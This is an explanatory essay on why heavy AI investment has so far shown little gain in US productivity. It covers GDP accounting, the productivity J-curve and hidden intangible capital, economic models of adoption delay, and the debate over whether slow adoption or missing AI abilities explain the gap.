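# Whether AI spending comes before measured economic output and delays it, and what that means for forecasts

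## How AI spending enters output and productivity figures

Technology companies are now spending enough on data centres for artificial intelligence (AI) to matter for the whole US economy, but AI has so far added little to US productivity. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested about $155 billion in long-lived assets such as buildings and chips in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and are forecast to invest about $755 billion in 2026, according to company disclosures compiled in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026). Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that AI has added perhaps half a percentage point in total to US productivity since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai.

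Economists disagree about what the gap between AI spending and measured output means. Some expect output to surge once firms have reorganised around AI, while others expect the gains to stay modest. Much of the disagreement is about what statisticians count as output and when they count it.

### What the spending totals contain

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets. For the five companies, it was flat at around $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then rose sharply in 2024. The $755 billion forecast for 2026 already looks low. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) totaled company guidance at the end of October and found $720–740 billion for four of the five, excluding Oracle. Those four spent over $210 billion in the third quarter.

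Not all of this money goes into AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of its property and equipment at the end of 2025 (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026, *The AI Buildout and the Economy*). The totals also cover spending worldwide. Wachter and Wachter find that they rise from 0.6 percent of US output in 2022 to 2.4 percent in 2026, but call the ratio approximate because some of the data centres are in other countries. The companies' financial years also differ. But the totals leave out smaller builders, such as Elon Musk's xAI and the data-centre firm CoreWeave. Together, xAI and four data-centre firms spent about $38 billion in 2025.

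### From a server purchase to GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the goods and services that a country produces in a given period. "Measured output" means GDP as the national accounts record it. In the United States the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) compiles these accounts, and its economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2025), in *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence*, set out the usual way of adding GDP up from purchases:

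GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

GDP includes net exports, which are exports minus imports. Suppose a US company buys a server cluster for $100, of which $75 pays for parts and assembly abroad. Investment rises by $100 and net exports fall by $75, so GDP rises by $25 before the servers are used.

The $100 of investment includes $75 of goods that other countries produced, and subtracting imports removes those goods from the total. The subtraction is easy to misread as a sign that imports reduce US output. Without the purchase, both entries would disappear and US output would be $25 lower.

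The $75 is an invented number, but a plausible one. *Technology Shocks, the AI Boom, and the U.S. Current Account* (2026), a note from the US Federal Reserve, shows that imports were about 70 percent of US high-tech equipment until 2019 and have been almost 100 percent since, or about 60 percent on a net basis. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but Asian firms manufacture most AI chips, and much of the server assembly takes place in Mexico and Asia (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, 2026). In the last quarter of 2025, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised US growth and net imports subtracted 0.61, according to Federal Reserve estimates reported in Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). The difference of about 0.14 points may be somewhat too low, because statisticians may miss part of the profit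 that US chip designers earn on hardware made abroad, as Carpinelli and colleagues warn.

GDP is a gross measure, so it counts the cluster's full value in the period of purchase and subtracts nothing as the cluster ages. A company's profit statement instead spreads the cost over the equipment's useful life, which Google sets at six years for most of its servers. GDP growth depends on the change in spending, so if the same company buys an identical $100 cluster the next year, GDP stays at its higher level but the purchase adds nothing to growth. Data-centre construction therefore adds to growth only while it keeps expanding.

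AI spending counts toward GDP whether or not the technology is any good. Klein (2025), in *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP*, notes that the spending would be massive even if AI turned out to be mostly useless. The economist Levanon writes in *Economic Outlook* that AI infrastructure investment "raises demand now and capacity later". GDP picks up the purchases at once, but the amount the economy is able to produce may take years to rise, if it rises at all.

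### Investment or running cost

According to Klein, the BEA counts a purchase as investment if a business uses it repeatedly in production for more than a year. Buildings, servers and software qualify, as does research, although companies book most of it as a running expense. Statisticians treat electricity and components for manufacturing as intermediate inputs, which a business buys and uses up in making something else. These do not enter GDP separately because the price of the final product already includes them.

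Highfill and colleagues give the example of a software company that pays $25 for a three-month licence to an AI code generator and uses it to write a program, which it sells for $100. The buyer's $100 counts as investment, and GDP is $100. The AI provider contributes $25 of that value added and the software company contributes the other $75. GDP would also have been $100 if the company had written the same program without the licence and sold it at the same price. The licence by itself only moves income from one firm to another. AI raises GDP here if the company now writes more or better software, and that gain would appear in the company's own results without being attributed to AI.

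The table sorts some typical transactions, mostly after examples from Carpinelli and colleagues.

| Transaction | Entry in the accounts | Direct effect on US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| A household pays for a chatbot subscription | Consumption | Positive |
| An AI company rents cloud computing to train a model | Investment, as research | Positive |
| A government department runs AI models on a commercial cloud | Government spending | Positive |
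| A foreign firm uses a data centre in the United States | Exports | Positive |
| A US firm buys chatbot subscriptions for its staff | Intermediate input | None, unless the firm's own output grows |

Most business use seems to fall in the bottom row. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at US firms for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that most adopters rent AI from outside providers and invest little themselves.

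This affects how soon finished data centres will add to GDP through what they sell. Carpinelli and colleagues think they could do so within months, on a scale comparable to the investment itself. At the rental prices they use, a fully occupied data centre earns back its cost in about a year. But they also assume that final users buy a large share of the computing, and they know of no data on how purchases divide between final users and firms. If firms buy most of it, as the survey gives some reason to suspect, much of the revenue will be offset in GDP by the buyers' higher costs until those firms produce more.

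### Labour productivity and total factor productivity

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. In the US nonfarm business sector it grew by 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since late 2019 it has grown by 2.3 percent a year, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle. Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues trace this pickup mainly to causes that predate generative AI, and judge AI's aggregate effect to be small so far (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026).

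An hour of work can yield more because the worker has more equipment or because the worker and the equipment together achieve more. Economists separate the two with a simple sum:

growth in labour productivity = (capital's share of income × growth in capital per hour) + growth in total factor productivity

Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in recorded labour and capital does not explain. When capital earns a third of all income and capital per hour worked grows by 3 percent, labour productivity rises by 1 percent even if nobody has found a better way to do anything. A country that builds many data centres can get this kind of growth for a while. TFP is closer than labour productivity to what people mean when they ask whether AI makes the economy more productive, but because it is a residual, it also includes every error in the other terms.

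Economists disagree about whether the recent labour productivity figures reflect changes in TFP. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng in July 2026 that higher TFP did not explain the labour productivity growth of 2024 and 2025. Syverson (2026), an economist at the University of Chicago, says the recent pattern in labour productivity also appears in TFP.

Such disputes are hard to settle when the effect is as small as Furman's half a point. Even if all of it fell in the last two years, it would come to a quarter of a point a year. In November, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* put productivity growth over twelve months at 2.1 percent, and its December release raised the figure for the same period to 2.4 percent. That routine revision was as large as the annual effect economists are looking for. An upward revision also led Imas, in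 *What is the impact of AI on productivity*, to see signs of AI gains in the aggregate data in March 2026. The lack of a clear signal in the national figures is therefore weak evidence that AI has no effect, and one good quarter is equally weak evidence that the surge has begun.

### Three delays that people confuse

Those who expect a surge usually start from the idea that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity and the computer. Carollo and colleagues say such a technology spreads widely, leads to further inventions and keeps improving at its core, and they think AI does all three. The benefits rarely come immediately, because firms have to retrain staff and redesign work. Syverson classes this effort as intangible investment, which is spending on lasting assets without physical form. The accounts include some intangibles, such as software and research, but mostly leave out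 retraining and reorganisation.

Suppose a firm's 100 employees produce $100 of services an hour. The firm moves ten of them to redesigning its work around AI, and sales drop to $90 an hour. This is a real delay, because the firm has given up current production for the sake of later production. Customers get $10 less in services each hour, and no change in bookkeeping would restore those services.

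Suppose also that the redesign is worth $10 for each hour the ten people work on it. If they had been constructing an office building of the same value, statisticians would have added $10 of investment and total output would have stayed at $100. Statisticians do not count the redesign as investment, so measured output per hour falls by a tenth, even though true productivity, with the new asset included, has not changed. This is a recorded delay, because the asset exists but is missing from the accounts. Later, when the redesign begins to raise sales, measured productivity is too high because the accounts include the extra sales but not the asset that helps produce them. Economists call this dip and overshoot the productivity J-curve.

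A competitor that has done nothing about AI still sells its usual $100 of output an hour, which statisticians count correctly, but it could sell $120 with a system already on the market. This delay is the adoption lag, the time between an AI system being able to do a task and its wide use for that task.

As the example shows, a firm can have both a real delay in output and a delay in recording it, which is probably why people confuse the two. Identifying each requires different evidence. If the delay is mostly in recording, a better count of intangible investment would reveal output that already exists, but it would reveal nothing if the cause is slow adoption, which may not end soon. Real delays can also affect firms that don't use AI, when data-centre builders outbid other producers for materials. Carollo and colleagues report that prices of inputs such as memory chips have risen, and that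 the boom's price effects have been large enough to raise overall inflation.

In the remarks Feng reported, Furman sorts US firms in much the same way. Some have hired many people to work out how to use AI, which raises hours worked but not output. Perhaps one in ten has worked out how to use it and gained a lot. Most have not used it at scale. These are an experienced observer's impressions, not a count, but if they are roughly right, more firms are waiting to adopt AI than are reorganising to use it without yet raising output.

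### Capability timelines and economic timelines

A capability timeline is a forecast of when AI systems will be able to do given things, while an economic timeline is a forecast of when AI will change output, productivity or growth by a given amount. One common measure of capability comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of software task that a model completes with 50 percent success, based on how many hours the task takes a human expert. That length has been doubling every few months.

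Soto and colleagues caution against the common practice of inferring when productivity will rise from how fast AI capabilities improve, since METR's measure of capability tracks what is technically feasible, not what is worth a firm's money. A firm has to pay once to fit the system into its own software and routines, a cost that outsiders can hardly observe, and then again each time it runs the model. Either cost can make a system that passes every test more expensive than the existing staff. Conversely, Furman argues that productivity could keep rising for some time even if models never improved again, because firms use only a fraction of what current models can do.

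A forecast of when AI will affect the economy also depends on which figure the forecaster picks. A prediction that AI will add a percentage point to US GDP growth by a certain year could come true through data centre construction alone, even if no AI system did any work that people do now. For AI to add a point to total factor productivity (TFP) growth, firms would have to get more output from the labour and capital they already have.

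## The view that output is delayed while firms build unrecorded capital

Firms that reorganise around a general-purpose technology build capital that the accounts mostly miss. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) describe the resulting J-curve with a formula for the error in official total factor productivity (TFP) growth. They think that the more transformative the technology is, the more likely official figures are to understate productivity growth at first.

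If the three economists are right, productivity growth can be weak during an AI boom even if AI is very valuable. Weak growth is not evidence that AI is valuable, because a useless technology would also leave productivity growth weak. The argument depends on how much hidden capital firms are building, which the economists offer a way to estimate.

### How measured growth departs from true growth

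The usual calculation of TFP starts from a production function:

Y = A × F(K, L)

Y is measured output, K is recorded capital, L is labour and A is total factor productivity. F is the rule that turns capital and labour into output, and doubling both inputs doubles the result. If markets are fully competitive, each input earns what it adds to output, so its share of income gives the weight of its growth. With g for a growth rate and s for a payment as a share of measured output, TFP growth is what remains:

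gA = gY − sK × gK − sL × gL

Brynjolfsson and colleagues add a stock of unrecorded capital, U, which includes things like trained staff and new routines. Firms build it up through unrecorded investment, I, at a price of p per unit. True output includes this investment, and the unrecorded stock helps to produce it:

Y + p × I = B × F(K, L, U)

B is true TFP, and F now has three inputs. If h is the unrecorded part of true output, that is p × I divided by Y + p × I, true TFP growth is

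gB = (1 − h) × (gY − sK × gK − sL × gL − sU × gU) + h × gI

This differs from the standard formula in two ways. It subtracts the growth that comes from unrecorded capital, and it adds the growth of unrecorded investment, because that investment is output too. The error in the official figure is the difference between the two results:

gA − gB = h × (gA − gI) + (1 − h) × sU × gU

The first term covers output that statisticians miss, and is negative when unrecorded investment grows faster than measured TFP. The second term covers output that they count but attribute to the wrong cause. For example, when training that a firm paid for years earlier raises its sales, statisticians record the increase as a gain in efficiency.

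Early in a technology's life, the unrecorded stock is tiny and firms are adding to it quickly, so the first term is negative, the second is close to zero, and measured growth is too low. Once the stock is large and investment in it slows, the second term outweighs the first and measured growth is too high. The turning point depends on how much the stock earns. If its earnings roughly equal what firms invest in it, and TFP growth is small, measured growth is too low for as long as unrecorded investment grows faster than the stock.

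Suppose an economy produces 100 units with a fixed workforce and fixed recorded capital. It then moves 2 units of effort from ordinary production into retraining. When the retraining ends, the staff return to ordinary production, and their new skills add 3 units.

| | Before | During retraining | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured output | 100 | 98 | 103 |
| Unrecorded retraining | 0 | 2 | 0 |
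| True output | 100 | 100 | 103 |

Between the last two periods, measured output grows by 5.1 percent and true output by 3 percent. Statisticians would attribute all 5.1 percent to TFP because hours and recorded capital have not changed, but none of it is TFP growth. Two of the five additional units come from people returning to their old work, and the other three come from skills the economy had already invested in.

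A forecaster who took the 5.1 percent as the new trend would be badly wrong, because the economy can end its retraining only once.

### Estimating hidden capital from share prices

Nobody has counted this capital directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer it from the stock market. A company might own $1 billion of computers and have spent another $1 billion training staff to use them. Its balance sheet would list only the computers. If investors understand what the training is worth, they will value the company at about $2 billion, and the extra $1 billion is an estimate of the hidden capital.

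For research spending, the paper compares the market values and recorded assets of listed US companies from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of ordinary assets was associated with about one dollar of market value, while each dollar of accumulated research spending was associated with $1.50 to $2.80, depending on the controls. The paper interprets this as roughly one dollar of unrecorded capital for every dollar of research spending.

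They had no comparable company data for computer hardware and software, so they assumed that each recorded dollar of these goes with $10 of market value, $9 of it from hidden capital. They based this mainly on an earlier study by Brynjolfsson, Lorin Hitt and Shinkyu Yang, who found about $12 of market value, with a standard error of $4.

To turn these ratios into productivity figures, they needed a version of the formula that does without the earnings of hidden capital, which nobody observes. They assumed that the hidden stock grows as fast as recorded capital. They also allowed for the usual practice of crediting recorded capital with all income that labour does not receive. The formula then becomes

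gB = (1 − h) × gA + h × (gI − gK)

If hidden investment makes up 10 percent of true output and grows by 8 percent a year, while capital grows by 3 percent and measured TFP by 1 percent, true TFP grows by 1.4 percent.

On this basis, US TFP was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. In the journal version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) attribute the 2017 gap to hardware and software, with software alone raising the level by 12.4 percent. Research makes almost no difference, even though a large amount of hidden capital goes with it. Companies have invested in research at a steady pace for decades, so the output that statisticians miss nearly cancels out the output they credit to the wrong cause. Even a large amount of hidden investment therefore doesn't produce a J-curve unless the pace of investment increases.

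The adjustment also fails to explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. Measured TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017. With hidden capital included, it fell from 2.20 to 0.71 percent, a larger drop. Hidden investment was already high in the first period, so counting it raises growth more in that period than in the second. Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed that each dollar of software came with the same amount of hidden capital throughout. The result could change if that amount was higher in recent years than in the 1990s.

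For AI, they made only a rough calculation. US output growth had slowed by 0.55 percentage points between 2000–2007 and 2010–2017, or about $107 billion a year. Companies' recorded AI investment was $26–39 billion in 2016. Unrecorded investment of 2.7 to 4.1 times that amount would have accounted for the gap in 2017. They considered this ratio plausible, but concluded that AI could explain little of the weak growth in earlier years, when firms spent far less on it.

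Repeating this calculation with today's much larger spending would be risky. The method finds only hidden capital that accompanies recorded assets, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge. A few companies now own most of the AI hardware, while most firms that use AI rent it, according to the executive survey by Baslandze and colleagues. An insurer may spend heavily on redesigning its claims department around a rented model, but it has hardly any recorded AI assets that the method could link to that work.

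### Market power and overvaluation

A company's market value can exceed the value of its recorded assets for reasons other than unrecorded capital. A software company with few competitors can charge high prices, and investors will pay for the expected profits, but its market position does not help the economy produce more. Investors can also be too optimistic. If markets are not competitive or share prices are wrong, the method would count monopoly profits and bubbles as productive assets. This matters a good deal for AI, where share prices depend heavily on profits that companies have yet to earn.

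Some of the results for research weaken the objection. Ordinary assets have a market value close to their cost, which would be odd if investors overvalued all companies alike. In some versions of the analysis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared each company only with itself over time, which removes any permanent advantage such as a dominant market position. Each dollar of research was still associated with more than a dollar of market value, although the ratio was lower. These checks cannot rule out market power that grows along with a company's research.

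They also do not cover software, which accounts for most of the 15.9 percent. For software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues show results for ratios of 5, 3 and 2 as well as 10, and they consider the effect notable even at the lower values. But if software came with only as much hidden capital as research does, about one dollar for every measured dollar, hidden investment would be a ninth of what they assumed, and the software adjustment would shrink to something like 1 or 2 percent. Firms clearly do spend money on unrecorded reorganisation, so the direction of the error seems fairly certain, but its size is much less so.

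### Models in which current production falls

Another group of models concerns the real delay, in which people have fewer goods and services while firms prepare for a new technology.

Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, model an economy in which better general-purpose technologies arrive one after another. Producers cannot use a new technology until enough compatible inputs exist, such as specialised machines. While some people develop these inputs, the rest keep using the old technology. During this sowing phase, output and productivity grow slowly or even decline. Growth picks up in the reaping phase, once there are enough inputs, and the next technology restarts the cycle. They simulated the model over a wide range of assumptions, so their work shows that such a cycle can happen, but not how long it would last.

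The dip may also be hard to recognise in national figures. In Helpman and Trajtenberg's later paper, *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, sectors adopt the technology at different times, and the economy goes through a series of two-phase cycles before sustained growth begins. If AI spreads this way, software firms could already be benefiting while hospitals are still investing, and the national total might never form a clear J.

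*Can Technology Improvements Cause Productivity Slowdowns?* (Hornstein and Krusell, 1996) attributes the delay to learning. In the model, all new investment goes into new plants. A new plant starts at 80 percent of its potential because its staff lack experience, and it closes 30 percent of the remaining gap each year. The rate at which equipment improves then rises from 3.2 to 4.1 percent a year, roughly the change Hornstein and Krusell estimate for the United States around 1973. Labour moves to the newest plants, where experience is lowest, and measured TFP growth dips.

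Output growth does not slow in this version, because better equipment makes up for inexperience. It slows only if the new equipment is also so unfamiliar that plants start at 60 percent of their potential, and then for at most five years. When Hornstein and Krusell adjusted the official US figures for learning of this second kind, TFP growth in 1973–1979 was about 0.7 percentage points a year higher. They call their findings suggestive because little is known about how fast plants learn.

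They also consider a lasting measurement error. If a bank uses computers to serve its customers faster, its service improves but the number of accounts may not rise. As long as statisticians miss such improvements, they count the additional computers but not the better service. Measured TFP growth then stays too low, and no surge follows.

Two economists who commented on the paper when it appeared were not convinced. Robert Gordon of Northwestern University pointed out that growth in the model first drops and then rises above its old rate, whereas US TFP growth had fallen after 1972 and fallen again after 1979. He wrote this in 1996, shortly before growth picked up. Growth averaged 1.63 percent in 1995–2004, which is a rebound of sorts, whatever caused it. But it began about twenty years after the supposed break in technology, and the model allows for a delay of about five.

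Valerie Ramey of the University of California, San Diego, tested this view against share prices. Firms adopt a technology voluntarily, so they must expect later profits to outweigh what they lose while learning to use it, and shareholders should anticipate those profits. But US shares lost 2.1 percent a year after inflation from 1973 to 1979, which suggests that bad news such as the oil shocks mattered more than any hidden progress. Her argument is weaker if the companies that eventually profited most had not yet listed their shares. By the same test, today's high share prices are consistent with a productive delay, but they are equally consistent with a bubble.

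In the model in *1974* (Greenwood and Yorukoglu, 1997), learning also requires skilled workers. A plant becomes more productive only if it employs them to master its technology, and they cannot produce goods at the same time. Each worker raises productivity by less as the plant gets closer to its potential. Plants also benefit from each other's experience, because a new technology works better from the start once many plants use it, so every firm has a reason to let others adopt it first.

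In Greenwood and Yorukoglu's model, when the rate at which equipment improves jumps from 3 to 5 percent a year, no plant adopts the new technology for eight years, and it takes about 24 years for half of them to use it. Nobody is building unrecorded capital for the new technology in the first eight years, so that part of the delay is purely an adoption lag. Greenwood and Yorukoglu did not choose the model's parameters to match US data, and the 24 years should not be taken as a forecast.

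Output can also lag behind technology without any learning or hidden capital. *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, a 2004 paper by Basu, Fernald and Kimball, estimates that when technology improved in the United States, output changed little at first, while firms used less labour and capital and cut investment sharply. Output rose strongly only after several years. The three economists find this consistent with slow price changes. If firms do not lower their prices at once, they sell no more than before and need fewer inputs to make the same amount.

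Early effects distinguish this explanation from the J-curve. If prices are the cause, investment falls and output per hour rises straight away, whereas if firms are building hidden capital, they invest heavily and measured productivity weakens. The current AI investment boom looks more like the second case, although most of the spending comes from the companies that build data centres, and the theory is mainly about the firms that use them.

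### A model of AI as a scarce input

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, apply this kind of modelling to AI by treating AI hardware as a separate type of capital. They estimate that its quality-adjusted price fell by about 27 percent a year between 2013 and 2024. The stock of AI hardware grew from $15 billion in 2018 to $625 billion in 2024, at 2019 prices, but was then worth less than 5 percent of the value of US buildings and other structures.

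They then estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily AI can replace skilled workers and the equipment those workers use. A value below 1 means the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits what the others can produce. Their estimate is 0.89, which makes AI a complement, though not a strong one.

One experiment doubles the weight of AI in production, as if chief executives had ordered their firms to rely on it for more of their work. Output settles about 1.9 percent below its starting level because the economy now depends more on an input it has very little of and less on the inputs it has in plenty. Another experiment halves the price of AI, and output rises by about 1 percent as firms accumulate more of it. Making both changes together leaves output about the same, because the lower price lets firms build up the AI capital they need to rely on it more.

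The loss in the first experiment is permanent, so it is not a J-curve, but it could become temporary if AI kept getting cheaper. If the price falls 27 percent a year, it halves in a little over two years, but one halving only makes up for one doubling of the weight. Real firms can also refuse to use AI where it lowers their output, which the experiment does not allow, so the result is best read as a warning about forced adoption. The amount of AI capital is also a poor guide to output, because both experiments increase it by similar amounts, yet output falls in one and rises in the other.

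### What makes the delay longer

The more supporting work a technology requires, the more labour firms divert from current production. Greenwood and Yorukoglu calculate that GDP in their model would be 9 percent higher if statisticians counted learning as investment. They also cite a rough estimate by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that adopting new technologies costs about twenty times as much as inventing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that low interest rates may prolong the process further by encouraging firms to take on projects that pay off late.

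Poor coordination can delay this complementary work. A software firm may not write tools for a technology until it has users, while potential users wait for the tools. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* (Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, 1992) shows that if the makers and users of a technology deal only through ordinary market transactions, both sides innovate "too little, too late". Each side also finds it hard to predict what the other will develop. AI companies that work closely with their business customers might avoid part of this problem.

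Learning can continue for many years even when the equipment stays the same. Greenwood and Yorukoglu describe a cotton mill in Lowell, Massachusetts, that installed no new machinery between 1836 and 1856, yet its output per hour of work grew by 2.3 percent a year. In the British cotton industry, someone who had grown up in a mill could learn to operate a self-acting spinning machine in three months but needed seven years to learn to maintain it. Higher pay attracts more people to scarce skills, but they produce less while they train.

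Continual improvement in the technology can keep the surge from appearing in measured output. In the retraining example, measured output rose from 98 to 103 because the retraining stopped. If the economy had kept putting 2 units into retraining for the next version, measured output would have reached only 101. If the next version had required 5 units, measured output would have stayed at 98 even though true output had risen to 103. AI developers release new models every few months, and a firm that has just adapted its work to one may soon have reason to do so again.

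Once firms spend a stable share of their effort renewing unrecorded capital, the level of measured output is too low but its growth rate is about right. Measured growth stays too low when each round of renewal takes more effort than the last. This seems to have happened with software. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, software's J-curve began in the 1990s, and measured total factor productivity was still falling further behind their adjusted figure at the end of 2016.

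## Whether slow adoption or missing abilities explain AI's modest output so far

Models of the J-curve mostly concern firms that have already decided to adopt a technology. Most US firms have not yet adopted AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which draws on a US Census Bureau survey, reports that around the turn of 2026, 18 percent of US firms used AI in at least one part of their business, and over half of those used it in three parts or fewer.

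Today's models may be able to do far more than firms use them for, because habits, rules and old ways of organising work slow adoption. Or the models may still lack abilities that most jobs require, which would give firms good reason to use them sparingly. Forecasts depend on which explanation is right. If slow adoption is the obstacle, better models will bring the gains forward only a little, but if the models lack key abilities, output could jump soon after someone builds one that has them.

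### The case for slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and argue that an invention affects the economy only after companies have turned it into products and people have changed how they work. In a talk based on the essay, Narayanan set out four stages, each with its own limits:

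| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Products | AI code editor | Trials with professionals | Unreliable models, difficult last steps to a usable product |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

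Limits on AI adoption are strictest where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic developed a tool to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data already contained the answer. Such errors are hard to find in complex models. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as assessing criminal or insurance risk, and found that most still rely on decades-old statistical methods. Regulators also add checks, for example on medical devices.

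Product development is also slower when mistakes are harmful or expensive. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game did no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through practice and correction, but they had to practise on real roads, and their development took over two decades. Office work is less dangerous than driving, but errors still cost money. Employees also know a great deal that nobody has written down, so an AI system may have to learn it separately in each firm.

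Users also need time to adopt AI. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor note that releasing a system to millions of people does not mean they will use it. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before they answer, for almost a year before GPT-5 came out in 2025, yet fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. This is good evidence of an adoption lag, because the better models were already available. But the lag was easy to shorten, since use of the thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began switching between models automatically.

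Narayanan and Kapoor do not think AI learning to improve its own design would help much, because most of the limits lie outside the models. They concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to do this.

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is optimistic about the models and still expects a long wait. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) gives the example of drug development. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the number of new drugs will depend on how fast the US regulator approves them. A simple formula shows the effect of such bottlenecks. If AI can do a share *a* of the work and does it *s* times as fast as people, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

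1 / (1 − a + a / s)

If AI does half of a job ten times as fast as people, the whole job gets done about 1.8 times as fast. AI that is a hundred times as fast raises this to just under 2, and no model can exceed 2 while people do the other half at their old speed. Cowen told *The Economist* that the stronger AI becomes, "the more the weaknesses of the other factors bind you" (reposted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off*, 2025).

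He thinks some teamwork is worse than this, because the weakest member determines how well the whole team performs. Economists call this an O-ring model, after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Once the weakest members are human, making the machines smarter adds little. Slow sectors such as government also make up a growing share of the economy. As AI makes some products cheaper, people spend a larger share of their income on everything else, so further gains in the fast sectors add less to total growth.

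Cowen guesses that AI will raise annual growth by half a percentage point, from about 2 percent to 2.5. He also gives this estimate in a talk featured in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026). After thirty years, the economy would be about 16 percent larger than without AI. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from a recent paper by the economist Jones, which also uses O-ring reasoning.

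The bottleneck argument weakens as AI becomes able to do more of the work. If the share it can do rises from half to nine tenths, the same tenfold speedup on that share makes the whole job 5.3 times as fast. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. As computing power grows, firms automate every task that is essential for growth, and people keep only some of the tasks that growth does not depend on. But the paper assumes AI has these abilities and describes the long run. Some bottlenecks also have little to do with who does the work. For example, a drug trial has to wait for patients to get better or worse.

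History supports the slow-adoption explanation less clearly than it seems to. The post *Big tech transitions are slow with implications for AI* describes how Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712, yet farmers were still ploughing with horses two hundred years later. Newcomen's engine could pump water out of mines, but it was too heavy to move, used so much fuel that it was economical only where energy was cheap, and could not turn a wheel smoothly. Much of the delay came from the need for better engines, which is a case of missing abilities.

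The same is true of self-driving cars and of part of Narayanan's list. A model as dependable as a good employee, and as quick to learn a firm's unwritten habits, would remove several of the limits he names.

### The case for missing abilities

Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, argues that firms have held back because the models are not yet good enough. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) dismisses the talk of slow diffusion as "cope", slang for an excuse that spares people an unwelcome fact. Companies hire people all the time, he says, even though they cannot easily tell who is good and a bad choice is expensive. An AI as able as a person would be much easier to take on, because it could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes and the firm could copy a system that had already proved itself. Patel also argues that companies would gladly spend trillions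 of dollars a year on AI that could do the work of knowledge workers, who earn tens of trillions, but companies now spend far less.

He thinks they most lack continual learning, the ability to keep improving at a job by doing it. He describes a biologist who had to judge whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher told her that developers could easily train a model to do this. But each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and a job involves a hundred such judgements a day. People learn to make them from experience and a few corrections, while training a model for each one would cost more than it was worth.

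Patel still held this view in August 2026. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he compares current models, which rely on notes from one session to the next, to a line of students who each play the saxophone once and leave notes for the next. No student will play well on the first attempt, however good the notes get. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agrees that continual learning is a major obstacle, according to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*.

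In a passage that Patel quotes, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will be able to join the economy almost immediately, as experienced and enterprising immigrants do. *Four ways Econ makes people dumber re: future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can do on its own what ambitious adults do, such as founding companies and learning new skills. Such a system would not need a manager to find a use for it.

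Replacement can be quick when a buyer just changes supplier. In a comment on the post about slow transitions, Gwern, who writes Gwern.net, recalls asking artists what they would charge for decorative initial letters, then giving up the search the same night that image generators became good enough. Gwern had no staff to retrain or department to reorganise.

Most firms are more complicated than a one-person website, and Byrnes's comparison has other limits. He says that AGI does not exist yet, so the comparison cannot show how fast firms should be adopting today's models. A hospital can hire a foreign doctor under rules that settle who may treat patients and who is liable for mistakes, but those questions are much less settled for AI. The comparison also concerns one newcomer at a time, and even a million excellent immigrants would need equipment and customers before output rose by much.

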